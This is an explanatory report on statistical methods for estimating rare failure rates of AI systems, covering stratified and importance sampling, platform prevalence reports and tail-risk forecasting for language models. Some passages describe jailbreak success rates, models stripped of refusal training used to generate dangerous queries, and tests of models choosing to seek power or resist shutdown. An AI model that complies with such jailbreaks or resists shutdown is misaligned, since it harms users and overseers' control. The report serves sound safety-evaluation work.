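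To measure completeness, AI models extract important pieces of information, called nuggets, from relevant documents and mark some as vital. In some versions of the test, NIST's assessors then edit the list. An answer's score is the share of vital nuggets that it fully covers. If it fully covers one of three vital nuggets and partly covers the other two, it scores 33%.

A separate test checks whether each sentence's first citation supports it. Full support scores 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one fully supported, one partially supported and one uncited. Dividing the 1.5 points by the two citations gives a precision of 75%, and dividing by the three sentences gives a recall of 50%. A company could quote either number as its rate of supported statements.

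Upadhyay and colleagues also compared AI models' relevance judgments with people's. The two sets of judgments ranked retrieval systems similarly but agreed less on individual queries. AI relevance judgments are therefore better suited to picking the best system than to finding the queries on which it fails.

Developers can also tune a system to an automated grader. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes several versions of one system entered in two TREC tracks. In the track with automatic grading, removing citations that failed a similar automatic check raised the citation support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and different versions scored almost the same. In the RAG track, where people graded the citations, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the human grades showed differences between versions that the automatic grades did not.

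These measures would miss much of the harm even if the grading were perfect. The completeness score doesn't penalize a false or dangerous statement added to an otherwise complete answer. The support score gives full marks to a sentence that accurately repeats a false source, so an answer that repeated the satirical article about eating rocks could score very well. It also weights every sentence equally, so an answer with 11 well-supported sentences and one that gives a made-up drug dose with an irrelevant citation scores 92%.

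TREC could catch some of these failures by asking assessors to list statements that an answer must not make. Physicians did this for the health questions, and 22% of the AI Overviews for those questions included a claim to avoid. To estimate how many people would see such a claim, testers would still need to know how often users ask each question.

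## Sampling risky queries more heavily and correcting for it

Grading is often the most expensive part of measuring a failure rate, and nearly all the grading in a random sample of traffic goes to responses that pass. If six responses in 10,000 fail, testers who grade 10,000 random responses will find only about six failures, too few for a precise estimate. Testers who have some idea where the failures are can grade more responses there, as long as they give each of those responses less weight in the average. Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1930s, and Meta and YouTube use it to estimate how often people see content that breaks their rules.

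### Dividing traffic into strata

In stratified sampling, testers divide traffic into groups called strata, such as health questions and everything else, and draw a separate random sample from each. They multiply each stratum's observed failure rate, r, by its share of traffic, w, and add up the results:

**Estimated error rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ**

A random sample from a stratum gives the right failure rate for that stratum on average, whatever the sample's size, so the weighted sum gives the right overall rate on average. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The sample sizes affect only how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth. The usual measure of that distance is the standard error, which is about half the 95% margin of error. If stratum 1 has a true failure rate of p₁ and testers grade n₁ responses from it, and so on for the others:

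**Standard error = √(w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + wₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ)**

Suppose 99% of a chatbot's traffic is everyday questions and 1% is risky questions. It fails on 0.01% of the everyday questions and 5% of the risky ones, so its overall error rate is 0.06%. The table shows four ways to divide 10,000 graded responses between the two groups.

| Everyday responses graded | Risky responses graded | Failures found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
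|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 100 | 6 | 0.024 |
| 8,200 | 1,800 | 91 | 0.012 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.014 |
| 1,650 | 8,350 | 418 | 0.024 |

The first row matches the mix of traffic and is about as precise as a simple random sample. The second row is the best possible division and halves the standard error. A simple random sample would need about 41,000 responses to be as precise. The sample in the last row contains 70 times as many failures as the first but is no more precise, because it has too few everyday responses to estimate the failure rate for 99% of the traffic.

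The best division is called the Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who wrote about it in 1934. It makes each stratum's sample size proportional to w × √(p(1 − p)), so a stratum gets more grading if it is large or if its results vary a lot. Grading one more response in a stratum lowers the squared standard error by about w²p(1 − p)/n². Under the Neyman allocation, this reduction is the same in every stratum, so testers can't lower the error further by moving a response from one stratum to another.

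The rule depends on the failure rates that testers are trying to measure, so they use a guess or an earlier result. A poor guess often adds little error. If they guessed that the chatbot failed on 1% of risky questions when it actually failed on 5%, they would grade about 900 risky responses, and the standard error would rise from 0.012 to 0.013 points. The estimate would still be unbiased, because the guess affects only the sample sizes.

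The everyday failure rate is harder to estimate because the 8,200 everyday responses contain only 0.8 failures on average, and 44% of such samples contain none. When there are none, the usual calculation treats the everyday failure rate as exactly zero. It then gives an overall estimate of about 0.05%, with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, less than half the true standard error. By the rule of three, the everyday failure rate could still be as high as 0.037%, which would put the overall rate at about 0.086%.

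A single failure in the everyday sample would add 0.012 points to the overall estimate, about 22 times as much as a failure on a risky question. A grader's false flag on an everyday response therefore inflates the estimate as much as about 22 false flags on risky ones.

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes the same problem at YouTube when it began measuring rare violations. In simulated samples of 1,000 videos with no violations in the low-risk group, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small. In another simulation, ordinary confidence intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. YouTube switched to the stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a small number of imaginary results to each stratum so that no stratum's estimate looks perfectly certain.

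### Giving each response its own chance of selection

Testers don't have to use strata. They can give every response its own probability of entering the sample, written π, and correct for it with a formula that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. Let y be 1 if a response fails and 0 if it passes. For a population of N responses:

**Estimated error rate = (sum of y / π over the sampled responses) / N**

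The factor 1/π is the sampling weight. A failing response with a one in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 failures when it is selected, so on average it contributes one failure, as it should. The same is true of every other failing response, so the estimate is unbiased whatever probabilities the testers choose, as long as none is zero. Stratified sampling is the special case in which all responses in a stratum have the same probability.

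An unbiased estimate can still be erratic. Suppose a sample from 10,000 responses contains three failures, two with a 50% chance of selection and one with a 1% chance. They count as 2, 2 and 100 failures, so the estimated error rate is 1.04%. Without the third response it would have been 0.04%.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to repeated draws from a distribution. Testers draw n queries, picking each query with a probability q that they choose, instead of its traffic share w. They run each query, grade the response and weight the result:

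**Estimated error rate = (sum of y × w / q over the n draws) / n**

On average, a query contributes q × (w / q) times its failure probability to each draw. The q cancels, leaving w, the query's traffic share, times its failure probability. Summing this product over all queries gives the deployed system's true error rate.

Liu shows that the most precise choice of q is proportional to the traffic share times the square root of the failure probability. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives the ideal q as the traffic share times the failure probability, with no square root. Its method repeatedly shifts sampling towards the kinds of query on which a language model has already failed.

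The version without the square root is ideal if each query either always fails or never fails, and testers know which queries fail. If failures are partly random, or testers know only the average failure rate for a group of similar queries, this version makes them grade too many risky queries. In the chatbot example, it gives the result in the last row of the table, where it does no better than random sampling.

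Both sources recommend a safeguard called defensive sampling, in which testers draw a fixed share of the sample from ordinary traffic. If that share is 20%, no sampled failure can count more than five times as much as it would in a simple random sample. Liu suggests a share between 10% and 50%. Researchers can also shift sampling effort among a model's possible outputs instead of among queries, as in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026).

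### Letting a classifier choose what people grade

Traffic rarely arrives sorted into risky and everyday queries. In a two-phase design, a classifier that takes little compute first scores all the traffic, or a large sample of it, by how likely each response is to be a failure. People then grade a smaller sample in which high-scoring responses have a better chance of selection. The scores affect only the sampling, and the graders decide what counts as a failure, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

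This works only if people also grade some low-scoring responses. Suppose a classifier gives high scores to exactly the risky 1% of the chatbot's traffic. If people grade only those responses and assume the rest are fine, they will estimate an error rate of 0.05% instead of 0.06%. They will miss a sixth of all failures no matter how many high-scoring responses they grade.

The bias can grow unnoticed. If a model update raises the failure rate on everyday questions from 0.01% to 0.1%, the overall error rate rises to about 0.15%, but an estimate based only on high-scoring responses stays at 0.05%. Testers who graded 8,200 low-scoring responses would find about eight failures instead of the usual none or one.

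Testers can also stop sampling low-scoring items by accident. Liu warns that if past samples from a low-scoring group contained no violations, a formula that bases sampling rates on estimated violation rates will set that group's rate to zero, and nobody will check it again. People trying to evade the rules may also upload more of the content that classifiers fail to recognise.

Pinterest guards against this in the system that Dobi and colleagues describe. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by its risk score. Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that even an item scored at zero can enter the sample. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. Before relying on a new version of the classifier, Pinterest checks that the old and new scores lead to the same estimate, within sampling error.

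In three policy areas, Pinterest's samples contained between 6 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples of the same size weighted only by views. This probably reduces the grading needed by a smaller factor. In the chatbot example, the best allocation finds 15 times as many failures as random sampling, but is only as precise as a random sample four times the size. When YouTube more than tripled the number of violations in its samples, its confidence intervals narrowed by over 30%, which would otherwise take about twice as much grading.

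Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size, which falls as the sampling weights become more uneven. The chatbot sample of 8,200 everyday and 1,800 risky responses has an effective size of about 8,400, although it estimates the error rate as precisely as a random sample of 41,000 would. The measure is useful for spotting extreme weights, but it doesn't account for the benefit of finding more failures.

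### Active testing of language models

Social media companies can train classifiers on years of past violations. Researchers testing whether a language model's answers are correct often have no such record, so they use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict which questions the first will get wrong. In active testing, they use those predictions to choose which questions people label with correct answers. The chosen questions are harder than average, so a plain average of the results would overstate the error rate, and researchers have to correct for this with sampling weights.

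Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* on tasks such as deciding whether a film review was positive. The method typically reduced estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with choosing the same number of questions at random. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model ten times its size.

The method failed in one case, when a large surrogate guided the testing of an equally large model on film reviews. Of the 45 reviews where the tested model disagreed most strongly with the label, 75% had the wrong label. The surrogate had probably rated these reviews as easy, which gave them a low chance of selection and therefore a large weight, so a single wrong label could distort the whole estimate. When Berrada and colleagues removed the reviews with the strongest disagreement, the method worked again.

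Those tasks required the model to choose from a few fixed labels. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to models that write out their answers and found that it did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attributed this to the sampling weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is difficult for the tested model.

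They replaced those weights with strata. A small model answers each question ten times, and researchers divide the questions into five strata according to how much its answers differ in meaning. They label more questions from the strata where they expect results to vary most, following an approximate Neyman allocation. This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision. On one general knowledge benchmark, 144 labels matched the precision of 200 random ones, and on a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 matched 30.

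These savings are much smaller than the fourfold saving in the chatbot example, probably because wrong answers are common on hard benchmarks. When a model fails on 10% of one stratum and 50% of another, √(p(1 − p)) is 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the Neyman allocation is fairly close to an even sample. On the general knowledge benchmark, even an allocation based on the tested model's true results would have cut the average squared error by only 17%.

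The same settings would not suit rare failures. The method adds 0.75 to each stratum's estimated √(p(1 − p)) to avoid neglecting strata that look easy, but √(p(1 − p)) is never more than 0.5. For the chatbot, even with the correct failure rates, this rule would assign about 130 of the 10,000 graded responses to the risky questions, when the best number is 1,800.

Disagreement between repeated answers is also a poor way to detect some errors. A model that finds the same satirical article about eating rocks every time will give the same wrong answer ten times, so testers will put the question in the stratum that looks safest. They therefore still need to grade a reasonable number of responses from that stratum.

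### How Meta and YouTube measure violations

Meta and YouTube both publish estimates of how often people see content that breaks their rules, which Meta calls prevalence and YouTube calls the violative view rate. Both are shares of views, not of posts or videos. As Facebook (2019) explained, a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. This weights each violation by its views, just as a traffic-weighted error rate weights each error by how often people submit the query.

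*Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report* (Schultz and Rosen, 2018) describes how Facebook (now Meta) sampled views at a higher rate where violations were more likely, for example in Groups if violations were more common there than in the main feed. Reviewers labelled the sampled posts, and the company published a 95% range. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, or about one view in 500.

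*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, describes YouTube's method in more detail. YouTube divides views into four strata by classifier score, and views of videos without a score form a fifth. Reviewers check about 4,000 views a day, and YouTube adjusts the sample sizes daily, based on violation rates over the previous 90 days. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, illustrated the method with an invented population in which 0.2% of views are violations. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

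| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Views sampled | Violations found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

The standard error of the daily estimate is 0.054 points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of 4,000. Doubling the number of scored strata to eight lowers the error only to 0.052. Reviewers find about one violation a day in the lowest-risk stratum, so a single day's result there is unreliable, but 90 days of results are much more informative.

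YouTube reported a violative view rate of 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 points, for the first quarter of 2021. Google (2022) reported 0.10% to 0.11% for July to September 2022. Barnett endorsed the method, but his conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, which is the margin of error in his table, not the estimate. He did not assess the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions, and he had no access to the underlying data. His endorsement is therefore good evidence for the sampling design but only weak evidence for the published rate.

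The published ranges cover only sampling uncertainty. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work. If that is right, those changes moved the estimate by several times the width of the earlier range.

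Meta said in the same post that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports. The next report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to better enforcement with language models. Some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Meta could separate the two effects by having the old and new graders label the same sample of views.

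The definition of a violation can change too. Stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised YouTube's violative view rate in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The rate also excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, and Facebook's original measure left out comments and search results. Meta has occasionally corrected old figures. According to its *Corrections and adjustments* page (2024), it first reported that violent and graphic content made up 0.05% to 0.06% of Facebook views in one quarter of 2020, then revised the figure to about 0.07%, above the original range.

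Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an outside auditor's opinion that the company's figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated. But the auditor judged them against criteria that Meta had specified, so the opinion doesn't show that Meta's definitions were good.

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that a small percentage is still a large number on a platform with billions of posts a day. The error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in one quarter of 2025, but it also estimates that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook in mid-2026 were correct, so about 9% were mistakes. The first figure looks better mainly because its denominator includes posts Meta took no action on.

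Even with these weaknesses, the platforms' measures are much more informative than most accuracy claims for AI systems. Google publishes a rate per view for YouTube, with a margin of error, estimated from a random sample that people have reviewed. It gave no such details for its figure of one in 7 million for AI Overviews.

### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Companies also employ red teams, people who try to make a system fail so that developers can fix it before others exploit it. Suppose a red team writes 500 prompts and 40 of them get a dangerous response. That 8% failure rate applies only to the team's prompts. To estimate the error rate for real traffic, testers would need to know how likely the team was to think of each prompt, and nobody knows that. Most queries that users send had effectively no chance of being included in the test.

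The number of failures a red team finds also depends on its skill and how long it works. A team that always stops after finding 40 will report 40 whether the system is safe or dangerous.

User reports have the same limitation. Pinterest found that confirmed reports were only weakly correlated with measured prevalence, and noted that some people don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. Facebook used to emphasise the share of removed hate speech that its software found before users reported it. That share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The share would be the same whether the company removed nearly all hate speech or only a tenth of it.

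*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends estimating missed violations from a stratified sample of the content a platform left up, because a simple random sample large enough to find them could be a disproportionate burden on companies.

A company can use a known failure to set a minimum for its overall error rate if it knows how often the query fails and how often users send it. Suppose a red team finds a query that fails half the time in repeated tests and makes up one in a million searches in the company's logs. That query alone causes one failure per 2 million searches, so the overall error rate must be at least that high. Adding the rates for other known failures raises the minimum, but the total still leaves out failures that nobody has found.

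Red-team results can also improve a later estimate. Testers can train a classifier on the successful prompts, use it to find similar queries in real traffic and make those queries a separate stratum. They then sample from every stratum with known probabilities and leave the red team's own prompts out of the calculation.

Researchers outside the company can use most of this method, but they usually don't know what share of traffic each kind of query makes up, which they need to weight the results. A panel of volunteers who share their searches, like the one in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, could provide rough estimates for common kinds of query, but a panel of a thousand people would be far too small to do so for rare ones.

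## Predicting failures too rare to appear in a test

Sampling risky queries more heavily helps only if the sample contains some failures. When testers would have to grade hundreds of thousands of responses to find one failure, researchers have begun to estimate the failure rate from responses that passed or from the failures of a model they have deliberately made worse.

A failure can be rare because few queries cause it, or because a model seldom produces it in response to any one query. To predict failures on rare queries, testers need to know how the probability of failure varies between queries. To predict rare failures on a single query, they need to know which very unlikely responses the model could give.

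### Forecasting the worst query

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the general problem of estimating how often a model produces a certain output when the probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Wu and Hilton used small models that always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so each input either always or never produced the output. They estimated the share of random inputs that produced it, for shares between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling, in which they searched for inputs that trigger the output and corrected for the search, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both methods did better than random sampling.

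That setting differs greatly from a chatbot's, because the output is a single token and the researchers specified the input distribution exactly. Jones and colleagues studied whole queries and longer outputs. They first estimate each test query's failure probability, either from repeated runs or, if the failure is one specific sentence, from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Even a query that has never failed then gets an estimate, so a test without failures still shows which queries came closest to failing.

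Next they turn each probability p into a score:

**Score = −ln(−ln p)**

The score rises with p, and it stretches out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and temperatures, shows that the highest values from many different distributions settle into one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, the highest score among n queries rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

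**Highest score among n queries ≈ c + d × ln n**

Fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test gives estimates of c and d. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents the worst query in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents the worst in 100. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in 100,000, which is then converted back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest failure probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth-highest is one in a million. A line through those two points gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

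| Queries | Score of the worst query | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% |

No query in the test failed more than once in 10,000 runs, yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that fails about once in 15 runs. The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the highest failure probability in the test had been one in 3,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 7% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

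### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method on query sets large enough to contain the rare queries, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They then tested four Anthropic models on 100 to 1,000 queries and used the results to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

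Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% were. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and uses that curve to estimate the extremes, was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. The baseline's fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the worst ones.

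A factor of ten is a wide margin. A forecast of 1.7% would count as a success if the true value were anywhere between 0.17% and 17%. The average error across all forecasts was a factor of about 50 (250 for the baseline). Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

The method did better at forecasting the share of queries that would fail more often than some threshold, such as half the time, when too few test queries had crossed that threshold to measure the share directly. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average, compared with about 4,500 for the baseline. For the chance of at least one failure when each query is sent once, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the baseline.

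Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response that contained a key ingredient or step as a failure. Their forecasts of the highest failure probability in the larger set of queries were off by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the larger set would be no worse than the test set was off by a factor of about three. When the larger set contained a query that failed more than half the time and the test set did not, the forecast had predicted such a query 75% of the time.

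The researchers also applied the method to ordinary use. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot) and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or resist being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

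Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may reflect how the prompts in a dataset vary more than how the model's outputs do. The line can still be used for forecasts, since a company needs to predict the variation between queries. But a line fitted to queries written by Claude applies to more queries written by Claude in the same way, and queries from people trying to get the same information might produce a steeper or flatter line.

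### Making a rare output common

Forecasting the worst query requires a failure probability for each test query, but running a query 100 times can't distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety tests focus on which inputs cause harm and neglect the rare harmful outputs that a model may give to any input.

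One way to measure rare outputs is to change the model until they become common, then work back to the original. Pernice and Aranguri blended the token probabilities of the small open model Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that had lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They measured how often blends in different proportions complied, then extended the trend to the original model. The method needed up to 30 times fewer outputs than sampling from the original to separate prompts that the original answered at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never answered. It could separate these prompts well and still get their failure rates wrong.

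In October 2026, Reichherzer and colleagues published a method based on this idea, called Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), and tested the rates themselves. ALE needs two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. At each token, it compares the two versions' probabilities and shifts them in the opposite direction to the training. Reversing the change by one step turns the trained model back into the earlier one, and further steps produce models that fail more and more often.

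In their main example, code for checking secret tokens, the failure is an ordinary comparison that can leak information through its timing. At 4.5 steps beyond the earlier model, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, or about 12%. ALE then assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line on the way back:

**ln(target rate) ≈ ln(amplified rate) − slope × steps back**

ALE estimates the slope from the same 1,024 outputs. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all possible failing outputs, so its percentage change per step is the average percentage change in those probabilities, weighted by how often each output occurs. ALE can calculate this change for each of the 124 sampled failures from the token probabilities, then average them.

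For example, if the slope were 1.6, the trained model, which is 5.5 steps back, would fail about 1.8 times in 100,000. If the true average slope over that distance were 1.4, it would fail 5.5 times in 100,000, three times as often. The estimate therefore depends on the line staying straight far beyond the range where anyone has labelled outputs.

The starting point matters too. When nearly every output fails, the failure rate can't rise much further and the line bends. ALE looks for the straight part by measuring how far the modified model's outputs have drifted from the earlier model's, which requires no labels. In one check on 35 failure rates, Reichherzer and colleagues found that moving the starting point one step further from the trained model left only 6 estimates within a factor of three of the true rate, while moving it two steps closer left 29.

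### Where reweighting failed

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 for short pieces of code and 12 for complete functions. Each estimate used 1,024 labelled outputs, and 37 of the 41 were within a factor of three of the count. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. ALE reduces labelling more than computing, because its search for a starting point also uses two or three times as many unlabelled outputs as labelled ones.

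ALE could also reduce the effect of grader errors, which this study avoided by using automatic code checks. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs, it adds about one false flag to the 124 real failures. In a direct count of a million outputs with ten real failures, it would add about 1,000 false flags.

The same 1,024 outputs can also give an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't rely on fitting a straight line. Each sampled failure gets a weight equal to its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the modified one. The estimate was about as accurate as extrapolation on the short pieces of code, but it failed on some of the complete functions, as these five cases show.

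| Failures per 100,000, direct count | Extrapolated estimate, as a multiple of the count | Reweighted estimate, as a multiple of the count | Share of counted failures that the modified model also wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 19 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 97% |
| 390 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 90% |

Reweighting can't count a failure that the modified model never wrote. In the first row, reweighting missed nearly all the failures and gave an estimate 77 times too low. In the second row, one unusual failure had a very large weight and made the estimate 11 times too high. Testers wouldn't know about either error, because they can calculate the last column only after counting the target model's failures directly.

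The second and third rows concern a function that reads a file that may contain malicious code. Training had taught the model to use a safe loading command instead of an unsafe one. In every remaining failure, the model used the safe command but did not handle an error. Reversing the training mostly brings back the unsafe command, so it is poor evidence about these failures. Extrapolation still came close in the second row, but that row had only five failures, so the match may be partly luck.

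Reichherzer and colleagues included only rates based on at least five counted failures, so the 37 out of 41 is no evidence about rates much lower than a few in 100,000. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short code. Extrapolation is most useful when a developer can't run enough tests to count failures directly, but then nobody can check whether the line bends.

### Giving promising outputs more attempts

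*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also from October 2026, leaves the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues adapted a technique from physics. Testers pause many outputs partway through, copy those that seem to be heading for a failure, and drop some of the others.

Suppose testers start 100 outputs, each with a weight of 1%. After a few words, five look more likely to fail than the other 95. The testers replace the 100 outputs with 50 copies drawn from the riskier group and 50 drawn from the rest, then let the model continue each one. The riskier group still has a total weight of 5%, so each of its copies now has a weight of 0.1%, and each of the others has 1.9%. If 10 of the riskier outputs end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.1%, or 1%. Without the copying, the testers would have expected one failure.

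In practice, the method repeats this step several times before the output is complete. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the testers sort the outputs, because each group keeps its total weight. Sorting them poorly only reduces the estimate's precision, as a poor choice of strata does, though the loss can be large.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, counting a toxic story as a failure. In roughly a million outputs from one opening, the model wrote a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 outputs per run, the best version of the method gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs. Direct counting would have needed about 2.2 times as many outputs for the same precision.

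That average is misleadingly close. Individual runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself, so even the average of 40 runs should typically be off by about 25%. The reference rate is about as uncertain because it is based on only 13 toxic stories. Estimates can't be below zero, so this much spread implies that a few runs were far too high and most were probably too low.

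The best version first sorted outputs by the model's internal activity, then by a toxicity score. Sorting by the toxicity score throughout was worse than direct counting, which would have needed only about 0.4 times as many outputs. This is probably because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic. Sorting at random was even worse than sorting by the toxicity score.

Liu and colleagues measured how often jailbreak prompts worked on larger models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reference rates were 0.25% for one request about illegal goods, 2.6% for one about disinformation and 3.8% for one about hate or harassment. With 1,024 outputs per run, the estimates for the 0.25% rate varied less than half as much between runs as they would with direct counting, but those for the two higher rates varied no less. There were only five runs of each, so these comparisons are rough.

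The weighted ensemble method has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the stories, so more of them counted as failures. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original kind of failure then gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced the milder stories. Most versions of the weighted ensemble method gave estimates within 2% of the reference rate. A company that tightens its content policy could therefore reuse old samples instead of generating new ones.

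### Scoring an estimate

If the true failure rate is one in a million, an estimate of one in 100,000 and an estimate of one in 10 million are both wrong by a factor of ten. The first might delay a safe product, while the second might lead a company to release a dangerous one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score for estimators that lets testers choose how much worse an underestimate is. For a true rate q and an estimate p:

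**Penalty = integral from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt**

The penalty is zero only when the estimate is exactly right. Raising α increases the penalty for underestimates. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The table shows penalties with ε set to zero, scaled so that they depend only on the ratio of the estimate to the true value.

| Estimate | Penalty, α = 1.5 | Penalty, α = 2 |
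|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Wu and Hilton used the penalty in the last column, which is infinite when the estimate is zero. To avoid infinite penalties, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Testers who need an estimate don't have the true rates, so they couldn't make the same adjustment.

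Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without it, on models with one, two and four layers. Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as zero. They also added a new method that works on the model's internal activity. It repeatedly keeps the states closest to producing the target output and makes varied copies of them, then estimates the output's probability by multiplying together the shares that survived each round. If 10% survive each of five rounds, the estimate is one in 100,000.

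With α at 1.5, the new method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. With α at 2, Wu and Hilton's older method did better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the older method might suit a cautious safety audit better.

However, relying on a consistent overestimate is a poor way to be cautious. The older method overestimates most for the rarest outputs, and testers can't know in advance by how much. They could instead multiply the less biased estimate by an openly stated safety factor, which anyone who disagrees with it can change.

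### What the methods assume

Every extrapolation assumes that rare failures follow the same pattern as more common ones. That is plausible for refusals, since a model that nearly always refuses may sometimes comply, and some wordings make this more likely. It is much less plausible for failures caused by a data void, such as the AI Overview about eating rocks. Failure probabilities for ordinary questions about food would not have helped predict it. Similarly, if one phrase in a million reliably switches off a model's safeguards, the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not reflect it.

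How far a forecast extrapolates beyond the test also matters. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked whether a test of 1,000 queries can predict the worst query among a million times as many. The gap is smaller for a narrow kind of query. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts asked about a particular dangerous chemical, ChatGPT would receive 25,000 such prompts a day and take almost four days to reach the 90,000 that Jones and colleagues tested.

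Jones and colleagues also drew their test queries and "deployment" queries from the same source, so they didn't study what happens when the two differ. Once a working jailbreak spreads, thousands of people may be sending what was the worst query in 90,000. They suggest updating the forecast while the system is running. ALE and the weighted ensemble method avoid this problem only because they estimate the failure rate for a fixed prompt. To get the error rate of a deployed system, testers would have to repeat the estimate for many prompts and weight each result by that prompt's share of traffic.

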